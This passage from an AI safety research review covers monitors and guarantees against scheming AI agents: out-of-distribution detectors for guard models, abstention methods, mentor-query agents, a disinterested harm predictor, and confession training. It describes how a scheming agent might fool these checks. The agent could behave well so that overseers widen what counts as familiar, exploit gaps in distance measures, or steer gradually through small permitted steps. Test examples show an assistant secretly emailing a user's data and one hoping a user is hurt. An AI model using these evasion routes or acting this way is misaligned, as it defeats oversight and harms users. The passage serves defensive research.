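- Training a classifier to be unsure about sample outliers improved the detection of most new categories. But it also cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images, which the system should ideally have handled without help.
- Adding a category for "anything else" worked only for inputs that resembled its training examples. A classifier for keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of other things, recognised bottles as unfamiliar but not hamsters.
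- Ensembles became less useful with more familiar data, because their members came to agree even on inputs unlike any they had seen.
- Larger models did better, but the improvement was slow.

Density scores have a different weakness. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers that follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model rates −2 and 2 as equally unusual, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A detector that gives larger numbers a higher score reaches 0.92, but designers can only choose that rule if they already know that unfamiliar inputs tend to be larger.

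The detectors can still do reasonably well on standard benchmarks, and many of the tests above were deliberately difficult. But a scheming model that chooses when to defect would also look for difficult cases.

### Adding a detector to a guard model

Developers can also use a detector to support a guard model, a safety classifier that estimates how likely a conversation is to be unsafe. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues tested this combination in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (May 2026). The training data of commercial guard models already covers most known failures, so the researchers trained their own guard model on a narrow set of conversations that left out seven kinds of failure, then tested whether it could recognise those seven.

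They added two detectors. One calculated the Mahalanobis distance from the guard model's activations, and the other measured how improbable the text was under a separate language model. They set each threshold so that the system flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations. The table gives the share of unsafe conversations that the system caught when built on Google's Gemma 2 9B.

| Kind of failure | Guard model alone | With both detectors |
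|---|---|---|
| Familiar from training | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| False claims about tool use | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 45.7% |

Without the familiar failures, the average rises from 31.3% to 39.2%. Adding detectors was also a more efficient way to improve the system than using a larger guard model. A guard model with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors did slightly better than one with 32 billion parameters and no detector.

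The hidden tool use test most resembles the payment agent's theft. In one example, a user asks whether 17 is prime. The assistant emails the user's profile and conversation log to someone else, then answers the question correctly. The full system caught only 2.2% of such cases, while the guard model caught 8.5% with the Mahalanobis detector alone.

The detectors also flagged harmless conversations that were unfamiliar. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model flagged none of them on its own but 98.4% with the Mahalanobis detector. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's familiar examples cut the rate to 7.6%, and the system caught as many failures as before.

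Adding unusual inputs to the familiar set is a convenient way to reduce false alarms, but a scheming agent could exploit it. The agent could behave well in 20 unusual cases and wait for overseers to add them to the set. The detector would then pass similar cases, including one where defecting would benefit the agent. Before overseers add a new kind of input, they need evidence that the model behaves well on it when the stakes are high, and 20 harmless conversations don't provide this.

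None of the tests involved a model trying to evade the detectors. The scheming cases were fixed transcripts in which the assistant writes out its hidden plan. In one, a user is furious at drivers who honk, and the assistant decides to recommend a walk along the side of the road, hoping the user gets hurt. A model that did not write out its plan would give the detectors less evidence.

The detectors read the assistant's reply as well as the user's message, so they weren't strictly input-only either. In the tests of scheming, flattery and control, the user's messages came from the same source as the training data. A detector that saw only those messages should therefore have flagged about 1% of them, the same share as for safe conversations. These cases belong in the upper-right cell of the earlier table. The improvement from 37.1% to 51.4% on scheming depended on text that the governed model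 would normally write.

### A guarantee against hostile inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) studies an honest learner facing an opponent who may choose any test inputs. People label n training examples using a true rule f, which belongs to a known class of rules with VC dimension d (the measure of flexibility from the backdoor game). The learner trains a classifier h on these examples. The opponent, who knows h and the learner's method, then picks n test inputs. The learner sees them all without labels and decides which ones to answer.

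Seeing the whole batch is essential because if h makes even one mistake, the opponent can submit that input thousands of times, and each copy may look normal on its own. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), a follow-up paper, notes that unlabelled test inputs are provably necessary for this kind of guarantee. Goldwasser and colleagues tested the attack with thousands of nearly identical copies of handwritten letters that a classifier had misread. An existing abstention method that judged each letter separately had an error rate of 76.8%, compared with 0.8% when the unfamiliar inputs were ordinary capital letters.

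Their main method looks for a rival rule in the class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs. It declines to answer on the inputs where the two disagree, then searches again until it finds no more rivals. The search can't end while h is still wrong on more than ε of the test inputs, because the true rule f would then be a rival.

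With high probability, the method keeps two numbers below roughly

√(2d log₂(2n)/n).

The limit applies both to the share of test inputs the model answers wrongly and to the share of ordinary inputs it declines. With a VC dimension of 10 and a million examples, the limit is about 2%, or 20,000 errors, so 20 defections would fit well within it. A further proof shows that for some classes no method can do much better.

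Suppose h is the scheming model. A second, input-only version of the method declines any input on which two rules in the class could disagree despite agreeing on all the training inputs. Its guarantee requires h to belong to the class too, but a scheming model may follow a more complicated rule than any in the class, such as "answer correctly unless this is a chance to take control". If every test input closely resembles the training data, the method accepts them all, and nothing limits how many the model gets wrong.

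The first version protects better against a hostile h. The proof of its error limit requires only that h made no mistakes on the training examples, so even a hostile h can't get wrong answers accepted on more than a share ε of the test inputs. But this version compares the model's answers with those of rival rules, so it is really a test of disagreement. It must also withhold the model's answers until it has seen the whole batch. A payment system could do this by releasing transfers once a day, but an agent that needs each result before it takes the next step could not.

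### Asking a mentor in unfamiliar situations

A low error rate isn't enough if one error can be disastrous. An agent that is 99.99% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps without a catastrophe. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) therefore study the total risk over all steps. At each step, their agent either acts or queries a mentor, who shows what she would do. They want the agent's total risk to approach the mentor's while queries become rarer.

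The agent has to learn which actions are safe without trying them. Plaut and colleagues assume that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. For example, a doctor who can safely disregard a spot 3 mm wide on an X-ray can probably disregard one of 3.1 mm that looks the same in other respects. Copying the mentor's action from another situation adds at most L × D to the risk, where D is the distance between the two situations and L is a constant.

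The agent follows a simple rule:

1. It proposes an action, using a standard learning method that favours policies that have matched the mentor's past choices.
2. It finds the most similar situation in which a query showed the mentor taking that same action.
3. It acts if the distance to that situation is at most r, and otherwise makes a query.

The learning method keeps mistakes rare, and the distance check keeps each one small. If r is chosen to suit the number of steps, both the agent's expected extra risk over the whole run and the share of steps on which it queries shrink towards zero as the run gets longer. This agent needs only distances to decide when to query, whereas the conservative imitator described earlier compares probabilistic models of a person.

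The guarantee requires the mentor's policy to be simple enough to learn. One sufficient condition is that an opponent who picks the inputs could force only a limited number of mistakes on a good learner. Another is that the VC dimension is finite and nobody can concentrate the inputs on a few chosen points. An agent that steers itself into particular situations could break this second condition.

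### When any agent must keep asking

Without such a condition, an agent may have to query the mentor at a steady rate forever. The proof divides the inputs into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is right, and knowing which one reveals nothing about the other sections. An agent that makes too few queries has to guess in most sections, and about half of its guesses are wrong.

Suppose the agent makes 100 queries in a million steps, and there are 10,000 sections. At least 99% of the sections never get a query. With L equal to 1, each wrong action adds an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. After about half a million wrong actions, the agent has only about a four-in-a-million chance of having avoided catastrophe, while the mentor would certainly have avoided it. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any agent whose query rate falls to zero, the worst-case chance of avoiding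 catastrophe also falls to zero as the run gets longer. This holds even for honest agents, and a hostile one can't do better.

Even where the guarantee applies, the agent may need many queries. If n numbers describe each situation, the upper limit on queries over T steps grows roughly as T to the power of (4n + 1)/(4n + 2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit over a million steps is 100,000 queries if n is 1, and about 720,000 if n is 10. A realistic description of an agent's situation would take far more than ten numbers. The agent might need fewer queries in practice than the upper limit allows.

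### If the agent itself is hostile

The learning method in step 1 is honest by design. If a scheming model proposes the actions instead, nothing keeps mistakes rare, and the guarantee on total risk fails. The distance check still works because it doesn't depend on who proposed the action. The model can take an action without a query only if the mentor took the same action in a similar situation, so each defection adds at most L × r to the risk. If L = 1 and r = 0.0001, 20 defections add at most 0.2%. But a model that added the maximum risk at each of a million steps would almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

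This protection comes from checking the proposed action as well as the input. Suppose the only possible actions are "approve" and "reject". The mentor has approved thousands of similar invoices, so the payment agent can approve a fraudulent one without asking the mentor. If the action also includes the account number, the agent has to ask, because the mentor has never paid the thief's account. The agent also has to ask about each new honest supplier, but usually only until the mentor has approved a similar payment to that supplier.

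The protection also requires a measure of distance on which similar inputs carry similar risks. A detector that compares text would treat two invoices as almost identical if they differed only in one digit of the account number. Plaut and colleagues say it is an open question whether standard detectors measure distance suitably, and the dogs that looked like cats suggest that some don't. A scheming agent could search for such gaps, which an honest agent would run into only by accident.

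Small departures can also add up if the agent's actions affect what happens next. *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell, 2025) studies this case. It divides the agent's losses relative to the mentor into those from reaching worse situations and those from choosing worse actions in the situations it reaches. The paper proves that any method that meets the earlier safety guarantee keeps both kinds of loss small relative to the number of steps, so the agent earns almost as much reward per step as the mentor.

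A scheming agent could exploit the first kind of loss. Suppose each permitted action can raise the chance of reaching some chosen situation by at most 0.0001. Over 10,000 steps, those increases could in principle add up to near certainty. The distance check might accept every step, because it checks only whether each action is close to what the mentor did in a similar situation, not whether the agent ends up where she would have.

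## Can a predictor be trained to have no stake in whether the system abstains?

Boutilier's weather forecaster exaggerates because he gets a kickback when the mayor books the hall. The mayor could hire a forecaster who gains nothing from her choice, instead of trying to catch or outbid him. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for AI, a design called Scientist AI from the research organisation LawZero. The acting model doesn't have to be trusted. A separate predictor estimates how much harm each proposed action would do, and ordinary code blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

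The proposal relies on the difference between predicting goal-directed behaviour and having goals. A good predictor must forecast what a thief would do and how people will react to its own forecasts. It can do this without preferring any outcome, and the training is meant to ensure that it never gains from bringing one about.

### Learning from people without imitating them

Most language models first learn to imitate human text. Bengio and colleagues worry that this gives the models human drives, such as self-preservation, and that later training on people's approval teaches them to influence people. The predictor therefore doesn't start from an existing language model.

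Its training data also differ, because developers first convert every document into statements that are either true or false. They label direct measurements, program outputs and proofs as facts, and record almost everything else as something that someone said. For example, "Hello!" becomes "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'", and a claim by the Flat Earth Society becomes a record that the society made it.

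The predictor then has to explain these records. If an email says that a supplier has changed banks, one candidate explanation must be the statement "the supplier has changed banks", and the predictor estimates how likely that is. Another might be that a fraudster wrote the email. Overseers can later ask about the bank account itself rather than what someone would say about it. The same distinction applies in the vault example, where one reporter translates the system's internal information and another predicts what a human viewer would conclude.

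The training target is a Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach by starting with a broad range of possible explanations of the world, favouring the simpler ones, and updating on all the data. The training loss must be zero only if the predictor gives exactly these probabilities for every question. Nobody can compute them exactly, so a real predictor would only approximate them.

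### Training without feedback from consequences

Bengio and colleagues' main requirement is consequence-invariance, which means that nothing in training may reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what its answers cause once people use them. For example, developers can't save several versions and keep the one whose forecasts turned out best in deployment. They can still train the predictor to answer questions about consequences, and they can add observed consequences to a later predictor's training data.

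Rewarding accuracy alone wouldn't rule out steering, because some forecasts are self-fulfilling. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and if the forecast chance of "up" is between 25% and 75%, the actual chance will match it. A predictor with a preference for 10 could forecast 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above. The number would drift towards 10, and every forecast would be calibrated.

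The formal definition of consequence-invariance excludes this predictor. It requires a predictor to give the same answers after any relabelling of possible futures that leaves the starting probabilities unchanged. Swapping up and down is such a relabelling, so a predictor that pushes the number up at 5 must push it down equally hard at −5. It therefore can't steer towards 10 from both places. It could still steer towards 0, because the swap leaves 0 where it is. The protection this gives in the real world depends on how many such symmetries exist there. When several forecasts would each be self-fulfilling, the surrounding code chooses between them by an explicit rule, such as picking the one with the lowest predicted harm.

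### Blocking a payment

Suppose the payment agent proposes to send $50,000 to a new account and claims that the supplier has changed banks. The designers have defined the harm as losing more than $10,000 to fraud this month. The predictor estimates the probability of this harm if the payment goes ahead (p₁) and if the system holds it (p₀). The gate then calculates the increase in the log-odds,

log[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − log[p₀/(1 − p₀)],

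and blocks the payment if the increase is at least α.

If p₀ is 0.1% and α is 1, the gate blocks any payment that would bring the probability of harm to about 0.27% or more. The predictor puts the probability at 2% for the $50,000 transfer, an increase of 3.0 on a natural-log scale, so the gate blocks it and a person decides. A routine payment that raises the probability to 0.12% adds only 0.18 and goes through.

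This calculation does not use the agent's 99% confidence that the transfer will succeed. The agent's story about the supplier counts only as a record that the agent made the claim. But the agent still chooses what to propose, so it could look for a fraudulent payment whose harm the predictor underestimates. Bengio and colleagues do not analyze such adversarial inputs.

Designers also have to choose the limit carefully. If the chance of harm were already 30%, an action that raised it to 50% would add only 0.85 to the log-odds and would pass. A hundred payments that each add 0.05 would also pass, but if the increases add up, they raise the probability from 0.1% to about 13%. The paper sets a separate limit for the whole deployment, but designers have to check or assume that the gate keeps the system within it. They also need a default other than stopping wherever stopping is dangerous, as it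 can be for a self-driving car.

### Would the estimates be accurate?

The accuracy argument starts by separating facts from claims, which gives the predictor a well-defined target. Bengio and colleagues argue that facts explain the data more compactly than claims do. A single fact about a chemical can account for what many papers and laboratory reports say about it, while a predictor that only imitated authors would have to account for each text separately. With enough data and computation, the predictor should approach the posterior, and confident errors, such as estimating the chance of harm at below 5% when the posterior probability is above 10%, should become rare.

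The proof that these errors become rare is short because it assumes that the predictor converges to the posterior for the questions it will receive in deployment. The paper supports its claims about facts and language with informal arguments and recommends testing those claims. The posterior could also be wrong about a danger that the data barely cover.

Even if the assumptions hold, the guarantee limits only the share of questions with confident errors. After any finite amount of training, the predictor could still be badly wrong on 20 questions in a million. If it has no stake in whether the system abstains, it has no incentive to make those errors where a defection would be advantageous, but the agent it supervises might still find them.

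### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

The safety argument asks how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would let the whole deployment exceed its limit on harm. Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C the most by which training can multiply that share. Then

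probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. The inequality follows from a few lines of algebra, so the main uncertainty is whether R and C are small.

The case for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, the predictor supervises a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical messages to each, so the predictor would have to misjudge 10,000 messages as safe. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. C should be small because training is not affected by the consequences of deployment. Training could favour dangerous predictors only if they happened to share some feature that does affect it.

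Bengio and colleagues call the chatbot figure illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But a neural network could make all 10,000 errors for one reason, such as a learned tendency to rate anything in a soothing tone as safe. They acknowledge in an appendix that dangerous predictors may be much more common if the harmful errors barely affect the training loss.

The argument also covers only harms that need many errors or very large ones. A single diverted payment might need just one moderately low estimate, so the argument may not cover it. In practice, no one can calculate R or C. Researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

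### Does the lack of a stake extend to unseen inputs?

Overseers would infer from how they trained the predictor that it has no stake in whether the system abstains. But training might produce a predictor that answers every training question honestly and underestimates harm on a few others. A scheming model can pass its training in the same way, and so can the evaluator-imitating model in Friedl and colleagues' theorem.

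Bengio and colleagues reply that the posterior defines a correct answer to every question, including questions about the future. Developers can therefore train the predictor on the kinds of harm question the gate will ask, without waiting for the outcomes. The design requires these questions to make up a minimum share of the training. Bengio and colleagues argue that this turns the problem of new inputs into an optimisation problem of how closely training can approach the posterior. However, training can include only a sample of the possible questions, so the predictor still has to generalise to the rest. The paper also specifies what the training loss must achieve but gives no complete method for doing so.

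The authors also respond to the worry that a hidden goal-seeking process could form inside the network. The predictor can support an estimate with a chain of written statements, each with its own probability. A hidden goal would either show up in these statements, where people could find it, or cause errors that conflict with the predictor's other answers and raise its training loss. The authors concede that knowledge the predictor can't put into words might escape this check, and that their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

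These replies make a hidden stake less likely but don't rule it out. Developers train an acting model to get results, so a model that schemes can still earn full reward. Training wouldn't reward a predictor for having a goal, so one would have to arise by accident. But it would be hard to confirm from the predictor's behaviour that none has. To show that a predictor violates consequence-invariance, a tester has to find a relabelling of the future that affects the relevant events, and there may not be a convenient one.

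### How a predictor might still acquire goals

Outside mathematics and science, few training records count as facts, so the predictor might learn to treat "this is true" as "people would say this". It would then be imitating human judgements again, including strategic ones. Bengio and colleagues expect "this is true" to keep its meaning because each factual statement has to fit with paraphrases, translations, measurements and contrary claims. They suggest testing this with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or about someone's claim.

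An accurate explanation of the data could also contain an agent with its own goals, like the malign hypotheses in the debate over Bayesian mixtures. The authors answer that an honest posterior would predict the harm such an agent would do, which would make the gate more cautious. This answer is reassuring if the explanation explicitly describes the agent, but less so if the explanation predicts no harm until it is too late.

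Developers could unintentionally select a predictor for the effects of its answers. A company would do this if it scrapped predictors that block too many profitable actions and kept those that customers like, even if the training code contained no reward for those effects. The rule against choosing versions by their results would forbid this, but it is harder to enforce across several generations of a product. Teaching a predictor to use tools carries a similar risk. The paper allows tool use that improves the current estimate, but warns that the safety argument would not cover training the predictor on the results of its own interactions.

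### Training the acting model to admit doubt

Bengio and colleagues report no experiments and have so far only listed requirements for their predictor. Developers can already train an acting model to report more of its uncertainty, but the same model then both acts and supplies the signal meant to stop it.

One approach is to stop rewarding guesses. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On 100 questions, a model with a 30% chance of getting each one right would average 30 points by guessing and score none by abstaining. Developers who optimise for these benchmarks therefore train models to guess when they are unsure. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date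 in each of three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising expressions of uncertainty, because adding a few tests for made-up answers wouldn't change the overall incentive to guess. Under the scoring rule that Terven and colleagues used, for example, 30 right guesses and 70 wrong ones would score −55. Kalai and colleagues' work is mainly a theoretical account of honest error. It explains why a model might bluff for a better test score, but it doesn't test a model whose goal is to act against its overseers.

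*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini et al., 2025) trained models to report their confidence accurately. The model answered a question and then stated its confidence p, earning a reward of log p if the answer was right and log(1 − p) if it was wrong. Like the Brier score, this rule is strictly proper, so honest reports earn the most on average. The researchers held the answer fixed and rewarded only the confidence report, so the model couldn't gain by changing its answer.

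They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on TriviaQA and tested it on two other question sets. The table gives the calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) and the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

| Questions | Calibration error before → after | AUROC before → after |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (used in training) | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.86 |
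| MedQA (medicine) | 0.45 → 0.11 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.54 → 0.64 |

The training carried over to medical questions but didn't improve calibration on everyday reasoning. The other models in the study also had fewer than 10 billion parameters. None of the models had a reason to lie, because only the reward depended on the confidence report. If a high report also let the model act, a large enough stake in acting would outweigh the reward.

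OpenAI's confessions method extends the idea from doubt to misconduct. As eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* explains, the model first answers as usual, then gets a separate request to report how well it followed its instructions, whether it cut corners and what it was unsure about. OpenAI judges this confession only on its honesty, so admitting to a shortcut doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* connects the method to OpenAI's view that training should reward openly stated uncertainty.

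Separating the rewards removes one motive for lying. A scheming model would have another, because overseers who read an honest confession might block its plan or retrain it. Developers also need a way to judge whether a confession is honest, which is hardest when the model has deceived them.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) tested a related method on models that did have a reason to lie. The researchers trained models to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked. They then told the models to pursue a hidden objective alongside the user's task without being caught, and questioned them about it. The questioning detected hidden objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means it missed none and raised no false alarms. Without the training, the score was 0 because the model lied. The trained models also revealed 28% to 100% of the details of their objectives, compared with none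 before training.

Encouragingly, training in admitting harmless mistakes carried over to admitting hidden objectives, even under strong pressure to keep them secret. But those objectives came from instructions, and a goal that developed during training might be harder to get a model to admit. The lie detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested worked well on lies requested by a prompt and much worse on lies trained into a model.
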